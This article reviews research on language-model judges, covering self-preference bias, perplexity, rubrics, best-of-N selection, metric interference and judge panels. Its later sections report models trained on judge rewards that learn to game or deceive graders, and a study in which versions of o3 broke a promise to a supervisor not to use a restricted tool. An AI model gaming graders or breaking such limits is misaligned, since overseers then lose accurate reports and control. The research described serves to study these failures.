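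But Mistral Small's self-preference can't depend on explicitly recognizing its own text. The model identified its own text only 8 percent of the time, yet it chose its own wrong answer in 73 percent of cases and improved the most after the change.

Some of the mistakes may not be self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to this experiment, using another model's wrong answer. Self-preference then remained for Llama 4 Scout but reversed for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

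### Familiar wording

A judge may favour text that it could easily have written itself, whoever the author is. Researchers measure this familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text unsurprising:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the text's word pieces)

If a model gives every word piece a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and at 0.25 it is 4.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the choices of eight language-model judges with the votes of visitors to Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with visitors 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the other answer. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest of any judge.

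That figure probably overstates the bias. Visitors preferred GPT-4's answer in 88 percent of these 2,238 pairs. Some of the votes against it must have been mistakes or matters of taste, and even an unbiased judge would disagree with many of those.

To find the cause, Wataoka and colleagues calculated perplexity for six openly available judges. Four of them favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, four of the six favoured their own answers about as much as they favoured other models' answers. They concluded that self-preference is a preference for familiar (low-perplexity) text.

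However, they couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the most biased judge, and only two of the six judges they did test had shown much self-preference. GPT-4's choices may have had more to do with its habits than with perplexity. For example, when a user asked for a list of "the blue items", GPT-4 preferred its own answer, which first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings. The user preferred GPT-3.5's answer, which just gave a list.

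Awuni and colleagues found stronger evidence in their study of model families. Answers from a judge's own family had an average log-probability of −0.69 per word piece, compared with −1.38 for other answers (perplexities of about 2 and 4). A judge's odds of supporting an answer were about 35 percent higher if the answer came from its own family, and about 12 percent higher after the researchers adjusted for this difference in log-probability. On the log-odds scale, the family effect fell by 61 percent, from 0.299 to 0.116.

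The researchers describe the 61 percent as a statistical association, so it doesn't show that familiarity causes that share of the preference. A model also gives high probabilities to claims it would make itself, so low perplexity may partly indicate shared beliefs. The researchers also measured only the first 400 characters of each answer.

Familiarity explains less in a study of rubric judging by Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own output with how often it wrongly passed output from other families:

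self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on own output / average false-pass rate on unrelated models' output

A ratio above 1 indicates self-preference. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 1.48 for programming, 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for simple instructions. Familiarity therefore can't fully explain the programming result, but it may explain much more of the other two. The matching was rough, and the higher-perplexity groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative.

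### Shared style and shared mistakes

Style does not seem to be the only cause of self-preference. Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase the rival's correct answer so that both answers would be in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall, but it rose, and the judges also became better at identifying their own answers.

Their explanation is that once the styles match, the judge chooses the answer it agrees with, and that any mistake it made when answering a question persists when it judges. But paraphrasing could also have weakened the reasoning in the rival answer, and the reported human comparison covered only the synonym changes.

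Another test compared the influence of style and belief by swapping the explanations. Each judge saw its own chosen option with the rival's explanation, and the rival's correct option with the judge's explanation. The three larger judges became more likely to choose the correct option, so their own writing could outweigh their original choice. The two smaller judges became less likely to choose it. Both style and belief therefore seem to matter, to degrees that vary by judge.

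Agreement may also explain some apparent self-recognition. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written each output. On the programming tasks, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. But a judge may identify a program as its own because it agrees with how the program solves the problem, and that agreement would then cause both the recognition and the favourable verdict.

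### Hiding names and rewording text

Hiding model names is easy, but it did not reduce average self-preference in a study by Ansari and colleagues. Eight judges ranked the same answers to 200 medical questions with and without the writers' names. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.24 places higher than the other judges did when the names were hidden and 1.15 places higher when they were visible, so showing the names reduced the bias by about 8 percent. After the researchers corrected for testing eight judges, only Claude Opus 5 had clearly less bias when the names were visible.

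Model names can still affect some judges. Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on two summaries and found that, on one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured whichever summary carried their own label. The swap had no clear effect on the other collection or with Llama 2. An evaluator should hide the names anyway, but shouldn't assume that this makes the judge impartial.

Rewording has a larger effect, but it can also make a judge reject its own correct answers. When Mahbub and Feng included cases where the judge's answer was right, replacing words with synonyms improved the overall accuracy of six of nine judges. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points, although it was one of the judges with clear self-preference.

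Restyling code without changing its output also gave mixed results. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its own incorrect program with a correct one from GPT-4o, restyling Llama's program raised the judge's accuracy from 39 to 50 percent. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy in the same comparison stayed at 37 percent. A program can check that restyled code still works, but a hospital has no equally simple way to check that a reworded summary keeps its meaning.

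### Rubrics

Pombal and colleagues tested whether rubric judging, which uses yes-or-no questions, leaves room for bias. They had 12 models from five families each judge its own output and the other models' output.

Two of their benchmarks had objective criteria. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas. From LiveCodeBench, they used 177 programming problems with 5,685 hidden tests in total, and the judge had to decide whether a program would pass each test for its problem.

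On IFEval, the self-preference ratio ranged from 0.98 to 1.47. Eleven of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two results were statistically clear. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, but the estimate is imprecise because GPT-5 failed only 32 criteria and, as a judge, wrongly passed 7 of those.

The ratios were much higher for several judges on LiveCodeBench.

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Own failed tests it passed | Unrelated models' failed tests it passed | Ratio |
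|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failed tests, or 38 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed the same share of its own failures, but its ratio was only 1.7 because it also passed 22 percent of unrelated models' failures. GPT-5's ratio was 20 mainly because it almost never made this mistake with unrelated models. Its overall accuracy could still be 97 percent because its own failures made up only 337 of about 68,000 verdicts.

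A model that is better at programming may also make mistakes that are harder to detect. To allow for this, the researchers compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio fell to 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 7.1 against gpt-oss-120B, but was still 12.3 against Qwen3 235B. So difficulty explains part of the original ratio, but not all.

These controls don't rule out mistakes shared between writing and judging. If GPT-5 misinterprets a problem, it may write a faulty program and later accept the same wrong result as the judge. Another model's program can fail the same test because of an error that GPT-5 easily detects. A judge with no preference for its own style could therefore still have a high ratio and would still pass the faulty program.

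HealthBench, the third test, has 5,000 medical conversations and criteria that are more subjective, such as whether a response communicates well. No program can check these, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges, one from each family, as the standard. They then calculated how much each judge raised or lowered each model's score, after allowing for how lenient that judge was overall.

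As judges, Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by 10.9 points out of 100, and GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6. Self-preference does not account for all of Gemma's increase, since four judges from other families also raised its score by 3 to 5 points. Judges that pass too many criteria tend to help weak models most, because weak models fail more criteria. Such leniency is a harder explanation to apply to GPT-5, since 9 of the 11 other judges lowered its score. But no physician checked these verdicts, and GPT-5 may sometimes have been right when the majority was wrong.

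Self-preference on HealthBench was especially strong for criteria about communication and emergency referrals, though the size of the communication effect was very uncertain. Both Llama judges graded their own output more harshly than other models' output, with ratios of 0.71 and 0.80.

Rubrics may still be better than pairwise judging. On IFEval, the researchers found much less self-preference with rubrics than with pairwise judging, and about as much as with direct scores. But adding criteria to a comparison may not help. In Ansari and colleagues' medical study, the average shift was 1.22 places when judges scored five criteria before ranking the answers, and 1.26 when they ranked a subset without criteria.

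### One criterion at a time

Yang, Hu and colleagues had the judge choose the better of two answers separately on each of five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity. The answer that won on at least three criteria won overall. This is meant to stop one familiar feature, such as a style of formatting, from influencing the whole verdict.

This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5 percent in four judges that had strongly favoured themselves, and they could still recognize clearly better answers. But LongCat-Flash-Chat's self-preference fell by 69.9 percent, so self-preference in the other three can have fallen by only about 10 to 19 percent on average, depending on how the overall figure was calculated. The researchers did not report results for judges that favour other models' answers, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

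The method also can't correct a judge's error on a single criterion. A judge that wrongly marks a dose as correct can make the same mistake when asked about accuracy separately.

### Longer reasoning

Asking a judge to reason for longer can improve its accuracy without reducing its self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval rose from 84 percent at its default setting to 92 percent with low reasoning effort, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.56. With high effort, the ratio was 1.63. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 with low effort and 1.60 with high effort. The margins of error are wide, so these results show neither a clear reduction in self-preference nor a clear increase.

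The ratio can rise when a judge makes fewer false passes on its own output if its false passes on other models' output fall faster. This may have happened with Claude, since it became much more accurate overall.

Asking judges to reason before choosing doesn't reliably reduce self-preference either. When Yang, Hu and colleagues asked judges to explain their reasoning first, self-preference sometimes rose slightly. On maths problems, Roytburg and colleagues found that judges that reasoned first still favoured their own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers. The difference was about 19 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B, 18 for the 14B version and 8 for the 32B version. A judge that works through a problem again may repeat the reasoning that led to its mistake.

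### Changing the judge's internal activations

A language model represents a text internally as lists of numbers called activations. In activation steering, researchers look for a pattern in these numbers that accompanies self-preference, then add or subtract that pattern while the model judges. This could reduce the bias without changing the text or the prompt.

The evidence for steering is limited. Mahbub and Feng report that an earlier steering method reversed about half of a judge's correct preferences for its own answers. The percentages they give are hard to interpret, so the size of the problem is uncertain, but pushing a judge away from its own text could easily make it reject good answers as well as bad ones. Steering also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which a hospital doesn't have when it uses a commercial model over the internet.

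### Using a judge from another family

The simplest measure is to choose a judge from a family that wrote none of the texts. Replacing a model with a close relative is not enough. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, judges from the same family ranked an answer 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This average combines the model that wrote the answer with the other model from the same developer, but their separate effects can be worked out. If the writer raises its answer by w places compared with unrelated judges, and its relative raises it by r, then

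(w + r)/2 = 1.27

w − r/7 = 1.22

The second equation uses the earlier result of 1.22 places, which compared the writer with all seven other judges, including its relative. Solving the two equations gives an advantage of about 1.4 places when the writer judges and 1.2 when its relative does. Switching to the relative as judge would therefore have removed only about a sixth of the advantage.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a paper on common problems with language-model judges, recommends judging with a model family that none of the systems under test use. It also warns that some bias may remain because different families' training text overlaps. Pombal and colleagues found that, on tests every model had failed, the largest judges from the five families agreed more often than chance would predict, so they were wrongly passing many of the same tests.

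An unrelated judge may also be less accurate. As a judge, GPT-5 passed 38 percent of the programming tests it had itself failed, while Llama 4 Maverick passed an average of 58 percent of the tests that models from other families had failed. Replacing GPT-5 with Maverick would probably make comparisons between GPT-5 and other models fairer, but it could also let more faulty code through. A hospital choosing between two models to write summaries needs a judge that treats both alike. If it is deciding whether a summary is safe to use, the number of faulty summaries the judge passes matters more, and a strong judge related to the writer may do better than a weak, unrelated one.

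## What happens when a system is tuned to the score?

A score that ranks ordinary outputs fairly well can still mislead once someone uses it to choose outputs or to train the system that writes them. A text can score high because it is good or because the judge overrated it. Searching for high scores finds both kinds, and the longer the search, the more the judge has overrated some of the texts it finds.

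### Half of the winner's lead

Suppose a model writes 100 drafts of one patient's summary and the hospital keeps the draft with the highest score. In this invented example,

score = quality + error

The drafts' quality averages 70 points with a standard deviation of 5, so about two thirds of them score between 65 and 75 on true quality. The judge's error averages 0 and also has a standard deviation of 5. This gives a correlation of 0.71 between score and quality, which most evaluators would find reassuring.

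On average, the highest of the 100 scores is about 88, but the quality of that draft is only about 79. Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of the draft's 18-point lead over the average draft. The hospital still gains 9 points of quality over picking a draft at random, compared with 12.5 if it could see quality directly. With 1,000 drafts, the highest score would be about 93 and that draft's quality between 81 and 82, so the score would overstate quality by more than 11 points instead of 9.

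The example assumes that errors have nothing to do with quality or with each other, and that quality and error follow the same bell-shaped distribution. If their spreads differ, the general formula is

quality's share of the lead = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Drafts by one model for one patient may be very similar. If their quality had a standard deviation of only 2, its share would be 4/(4 + 25), or 14 percent.

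Under these assumptions a higher score always means higher expected quality, but it may not when the errors are systematic. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into true quality, bias and random noise. A model can learn to exploit the bias but not the noise, because noise favours no particular way of writing. Suppose each unnecessary recommendation lowers a summary's quality by 1 point, while the judge's bias adds 3 points to the score. Adding ten of them lowers the quality by 10 points but raises the score by 20, because the bias adds 30 and the lost quality subtracts 10. The same judge may rank ordinary summaries well, because few of them contain more than one unnecessary recommendation.

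### Choosing the best of many

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much quality improves when a judge picks the answer. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100, and Landesberg measured quality using reference scores supplied with the data. Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. But picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that always picking the best answer would have achieved.

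Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts led to poor answers from every model, and both GPT-5's scores and the reference scores reflected this. That doesn't help anyone choose between answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27. In the invented example, the share of the possible gain achieved equals the correlation (9 of 12.5 points is about 0.71). By that rule, a correlation of 0.27 would predict 27 percent, not far from the 21 percent Landesberg found.

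GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so many answers tied. When it compared two answers directly instead, ties fell from 60 to 4 percent of pairs, and the share of the possible gain it achieved rose from 21 to 61 percent. Some pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the choice easy. The benefit was also less consistent when there were four answers to choose from.

Weak selection can still be useful. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that using a judge to choose the best of several responses consistently improved response quality.

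But *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes a case where choosing the output the judge liked best achieved almost nothing. A small Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judged them itself. Choosing the judge's favorite program instead of a random one raised the share that passed real tests only from 27 to 29 percent, while the gap between the judge's pass rate and that share grew from 20 to 59 percentage points. The model's weakness as a programmer probably explains part of the small improvement, since no judge could have picked a working program if none of the 16 worked.

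### Building and grading with the same metric

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) defines metric interference as using the same metric, or a related one, both to build a system and to grade it. In one experiment, the researchers had the translation model Tower produce 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence, then used a metric to choose among them. The table compares the results with Tower's ordinary output. COMET, like BLEURT, is trained on human ratings of translations.

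| How the translation was chosen | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 87.2 | 72.9 | 44.5 |
| By COMET | 88.4 | 72.6 | 40.2 |
| By BLEURT | 87.1 | 74.3 | 39.1 |

Each of the two metrics gives clearly higher scores when it is used to choose the translations, and slightly lower scores when the other metric is used. The lower BLEU scores don't prove that the translations got worse, since BLEU also penalizes good paraphrases. Human grades are better evidence. In a 2024 translation competition, a Tower system that used COMET to choose its translations was ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human graders.

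Grading with a different metric is the usual remedy, but it works only if the second metric makes different mistakes. COMET and BLEURT were trained on similar data, and in the other language pairs that Pombal and colleagues tested, choosing by either one raised both scores. Choosing by a language-model judge also inflated that judge's scores. When Prometheus 2 chose the translations from Chinese into English, its own average score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

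Interference was milder when a metric was used only to select the training data. Most metrics scored models trained on selected data above a model trained on a random sample, but each metric used for selection gave its highest score to the model trained on the data it had been used to select. The scores could therefore show that selecting data helped, but not which metric was best for selecting it.

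Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction that uses other metrics to predict the score COMET would have given a translation if COMET had not been used to choose it. With this correction, agreement with human rankings of the systems stayed at 0.828, and among the strongest systems it rose only from 0.678 to 0.685.

### Training on a judge's reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Unlike selection, which only picks from what a model already writes, training changes the writing itself. A language-model judge used as the grader may therefore soon be scoring texts unlike any that its developers used to validate it.

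In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a judge rewarded a small Qwen3 model for each item it satisfied on a medical checklist. The model's checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physicians' separate criteria for whether the answer got the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

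The checklist reward added up points, so a model could miss the decision that mattered and make up the points with easy advice. Making the answers 42 percent shorter did not help. Grouping the same items, and counting a group only if the answer satisfied every item in it, recovered about a third of the loss. A language model applied the physicians' criteria, so the study doesn't show that clinicians would have graded the answers the same way. The effect also depended on the subject. Two judges with no checklist both preferred the untrained model in medicine, but the trained one in creative and other writing tasks.

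A more accurate training judge reduces the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used three stronger judges to check the criteria that a model had newly satisfied according to its training judge. On medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the stronger gpt-oss-120B. Even with the stronger training judge, judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model overall, because the rubrics rewarded completeness and omitted other qualities that matter, such as conciseness.

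Studies with human ratings are fewer and more encouraging. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a standard rubric always scored model-written sections of research papers above the published originals. They revised the rubric until it favoured the originals, then trained a Qwen3.5 model on it. The model's score rose from 8.1 to 9.6, on a scale where human writing scores 10. In a blind comparison using their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model's sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. The test was small and the raters had designed the method, but the result suggests that training on a score can improve writing if the score reflects what experts value.

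*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also found that people, like the judges, preferred the trained model overall. Four judges preferred it in 57 to 62 percent of comparisons. Non-expert raters preferred it in 51 percent and the untrained model in 9 percent, and called the rest ties. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), which tested BERTScore and other scores as rewards, found one clear disagreement, in which people marked down a model whose long-winded answers had done well with the judges.

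Training can also teach a model to adapt its behaviour to whatever it expects a grader to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing a task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task.

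*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that a late version of the model broke its promise 87 percent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Before it was given any documents, the late version had broken the promise about as often as it did with the documents about finishing the task, so most of the change came from the documents about honesty. A good honesty score from such a model might mean only that it expected the grader to reward honesty. The trend varied between tests, and the released o3 might behave differently because it had safety training.

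### Learning from its own verdicts

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) introduced a method in which a model writes several answers, judges them itself and trains on its own preferences. The paper calls the hoped-for result "a kind of virtuous circle", in which training improves the model's judging and better judging improves its writing.

The same circle could strengthen self-preference, even though the model is comparing only its own answers. If it scores familiar wording higher, its most typical answers will win. Training on those answers makes their wording even more familiar, so the advantage grows in the next round. If the model later judges its own answers against another system's, it may favour them more strongly than before, even if they are no better. Mistakes could build up in a similar way, because an error that the model approves becomes a training example. *CREAM* (2024)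 found that overconfident verdicts led to a build-up of unreliable training data, especially in small models.

In Zhou's main experiment, which tested something close to this, a Qwen3 model answered school maths problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and was trained on those judgments. The share of answers it approved rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the judge did not become more lenient, so rewarding the judge's approval caused the inflated approval rate.

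However, judges from other families also became easier to fool. Llama's false-pass rate on the model's wrong answers rose from 48 to 57 percent, and Gemma's from 76 to 92 percent. The model had learned to make mistakes that look right to many judges, which is different from a growing preference for its own text. Researchers do not seem to have measured whether self-preference grows over rounds of such training. They could test this by repeating a controlled test of self-preference, such as the one with pairs of equal quality, after each round.

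Zhou had also kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, because only wrong answers can be false passes. When the model could reason first, it was right about 84 percent of the time before training, and the gap after training was only 9 percentage points.

When the judge had to write down its own answer before assessing the one it was given, its false-pass rate was 1 percent, compared with 72 percent when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer. This works when a question has one correct answer that the judge can find itself, which is rarely true of a summary.

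### What a separate check can miss

The usual protection is to keep a second judge and a set of human grades out of development. In a typical procedure, described in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same new answers every 20 training steps. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the other judge's do not, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. Only a widening gap counts as a warning, because a constant gap can mean that one judge is stricter.

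To test whether the training judge exaggerates a gain, an independent judge needs to grade the same texts. In *Autorubric* (2026), the training judge's average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 and an independent judge's from 0.772 to 0.795. The paper treats this as inconclusive evidence that the training judge exaggerated the gain, because the independent judge graded newly generated answers.

A second judge can't reveal mistakes it shares with the first, such as those Llama and Gemma both made. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models trained on one judge's rewards that learned to deceive other judges and score well on a popular benchmark. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) warns that people can also exploit such weaknesses deliberately.

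Human grades can catch mistakes that all the judges miss, but only if people grade the system's current output, because grades collected before training can't show what kinds of error training has introduced. The judge's agreement with people may also change. In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026), an expert agreed with the judge on 62 of 80 pairs of answers sampled during training. The paper suggests that agreement becomes harder later in training, when the answers are more alike.

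Reserved grades also lose their independence if developers keep consulting them. If the hospital tries 20 versions of its system and keeps the one with the best human grades, that version's lead will be partly luck, just like the winning draft's. A fresh set of graded summaries would give a fairer estimate of its quality, but it wouldn't show how a model behaves when nothing in its input suggests it will be graded.

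## Does combining several scores repair their faults?

Evaluators combine scores in two ways. They may use different kinds of score together, such as a similarity score and a fact check, so that one catches errors the other misses. Or they may ask several judges the same question and take a vote, so that the majority can outvote a judge that makes a mistake. The first method fails if a good result on one check can offset a bad result on another, and the second fails if the judges make the same mistakes.

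### Averaging or requiring every check

Suppose the hospital scores each summary for similarity to a reference, for fluency, and for the share of its claims that the patient's notes support.

| Invented summary | Similarity | Fluency | Supported claims | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one of ten claims gives the wrong dose | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| B: accurate, but reworded and a little clumsy | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

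If the hospital set a pass mark of 0.90 for the average, it would approve summary A, which has the wrong dose, and reject summary B, which is accurate. If it instead required the notes to support every claim, A would fail and B would pass.

Giving the fact check more weight doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the weight needed depends on how many claims a text makes. B overtakes A once the fact check has more than 58 percent of the weight. But if A made 20 claims instead of ten, its one wrong dose would lower its fact-check score by only 0.05, and the fact check would need about 74 percent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that no choice of weights solves the problem as long as every score has some weight. With three equal weights, for example, scores of 1, 1 and 0 average 0.67 and beat scores of 0.6 on everything. The paper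 concludes that a weighted average can rank systems that already meet a safety requirement but can't establish that they meet it.

Yes-or-no criteria don't by themselves prevent a combined score from hiding a critical failure. In *AsymmetryZero* (2026), a task passes if the weights of the criteria it satisfies add up to at least a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, an output could fail a critical criterion with a weight of 0.1 and still pass.

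*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark, combines strict requirements with partial credit. Meeting a strict requirement, such as leaving a project's existing tests untouched, adds no points, but a program that breaks one scores zero. The other criteria earn partial credit, which helps in comparing systems. Four of the models earned full marks in only 1 to 4 percent of their runs, so they would look almost identical under pass-or-fail grading. The hospital could do the same by rejecting any summary with an unsupported claim or a missing allergy, then comparing the rest by their average score for clarity and succinctness.

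### What each check should cover

A program should check whatever it can compute exactly, such as whether the patient number is right and whether every dose in the summary also appears in the notes. The dose check would catch an incorrect "50 mg" if the notes contain only "5 mg", but not if they also list 50 mg as the dose of another drug. Detecting that error requires an entailment model or a judge that reads the notes. Similarity scores can catch large omissions, but finding one missing allergy also requires a judge that reads the notes.

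*InvisibleBench* (2025), a test of chatbots for family caregivers, divides the work similarly. Fixed rules check regulatory compliance first, and a language model handles the cases that need interpretation. Certain failures override the numerical score.

Every added requirement can also reject good summaries. Suppose three checks each wrongly flag 5 percent of them. If the false alarms are independent, then between them the checks flag 14 percent of good summaries (1 − 0.95³), or about 135 of the hospital's 950. If they always fall on the same summaries, the total stays at 5 percent, or about 48. To keep independent false alarms to 5 percent overall, each check could flag only 1.7 percent of good summaries, so it would need a looser threshold and would miss more errors.

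If an answer must pass every check, one poor check can make the whole set unreliable. Sinha's similarity check flagged every faithful answer in HaluEval, so requiring it would reject all of them, however good the other checks were.

### Do combined metrics agree better with people?

In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a program that writes new judging criteria for a task, adds relevant metrics from a collection of 48, and weights them all to predict human ratings, using fewer than 100 of those ratings. They compared it with an older method that combines a fixed set of existing metrics. The table shows Kendall correlations with human ratings, with Qwen3-32B as the judge wherever a method needed one. Leaving ties aside, a Kendall correlation is the share of pairs of texts that a metric puts in the same order as people do, minus the share it puts in the opposite order.

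| Task | Best existing metric | One judge | Fixed set of metrics, combined | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.246 | 0.294 | 0.127 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.327 | 0.334 | 0.204 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.193 | 0.272 | −0.214 | 0.382 |
| Code suggestions | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | 0.074 | 0.276 | −0.119 | 0.365 |

The gain over the judge alone was largest for code suggestions, but mostly because the judge did so badly there, since one existing metric did nearly as well as the combination. For product descriptions, the improvement from 0.272 to 0.382 means the metric ordered about 69 percent of pairs correctly instead of 64 percent. The gain for chatbot answers was negligible. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, AutoMetrics fell to −0.034 on travel plans, while the judge alone scored 0.199, though both figures are very uncertain.

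The older combination did worse than the best single metric on all five tasks, so combining metrics can make a score worse. Ryan and colleagues think the new criteria written for each task explain the difference in results. The review *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) also cites a study of generated code that tried various combinations and found none satisfactory.

Combining metrics seems to help most where the individual metrics are weak. In *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, Jangra and de Wynter (2026) tested 32 metrics and their combinations on texts in ten languages that had been rewritten in another writer's style. They used human ratings to convert each metric's output into a predicted rating, then tested the predictions on other texts. Combinations improved most on style, where they did about twice as well as the best single metric. No metric was best for every language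 and criterion.

A combined metric can agree better with people on average and still be unsafe for approving single texts. If only five of the hospital's 100 graded summaries contain a wrong dose, weights fitted to overall ratings may mostly reflect differences in clarity and count the fact check very little. Fitted weights are therefore better suited to ranking summaries that have already passed the fact check.

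### What a vote can correct

Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20 percent of items. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two judges are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

If three judges are each wrong on 20 percent of items and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 10.4 percent, about half the error rate of one judge. If all three are wrong on the same items, the panel's error rate stays at 20 percent. It can even rise to 30 percent, because the judges cast 60 wrong votes on 100 items, and those votes could fall in pairs on 30 of them.

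A panel can also require every judge to approve, as the committees in *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) do before accepting a database query. If each of three judges approves 20 percent of faulty outputs and rejects 20 percent of good ones, and their errors are independent, the panel approves only 0.8 percent of faulty outputs but rejects 49 percent of good ones. If the judges all make the same errors, both rates stay at 20 percent, the same as for a single judge.

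Much of the interest in panels goes back to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which replaced GPT-4 as the judge with three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions with reference answers, the panel's kappa with human graders was 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, compared with 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830 for GPT-4. The panel cost seven to eight times less.

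Most of that advantage came from replacing GPT-4, not from voting. The best single member of the panel scored 0.749, 0.902 and 0.873, so the vote added at most 0.014 and slightly lowered the third score. GPT-4's results also depended on its instructions, and telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on the first set from 0.627 to 0.725.

Voting helped more with rankings of whole systems. The panel's ranking correlated at 0.917 with the one based on Chatbot Arena visitors' votes, compared with 0.883 for its best members and 0.817 for GPT-4. One reason may be that judges from different companies favour different systems, so their preferences partly cancel out. Pombal and colleagues likewise found that a panel of judges from five model families reduced but did not remove self-preference in rubric judging.

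### Judges that make the same mistakes

Researchers often express the overlap between judges' errors as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. ρ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges are always wrong on the same items. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so a panel with an average error correlation of 0.5 is never worth more than two independent votes.

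*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent votes. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent if the errors had been independent. The best single judge scored 71.8 percent, and on three other datasets the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. However, an evaluator can only find out which judge is best by testing them on questions with known answers.

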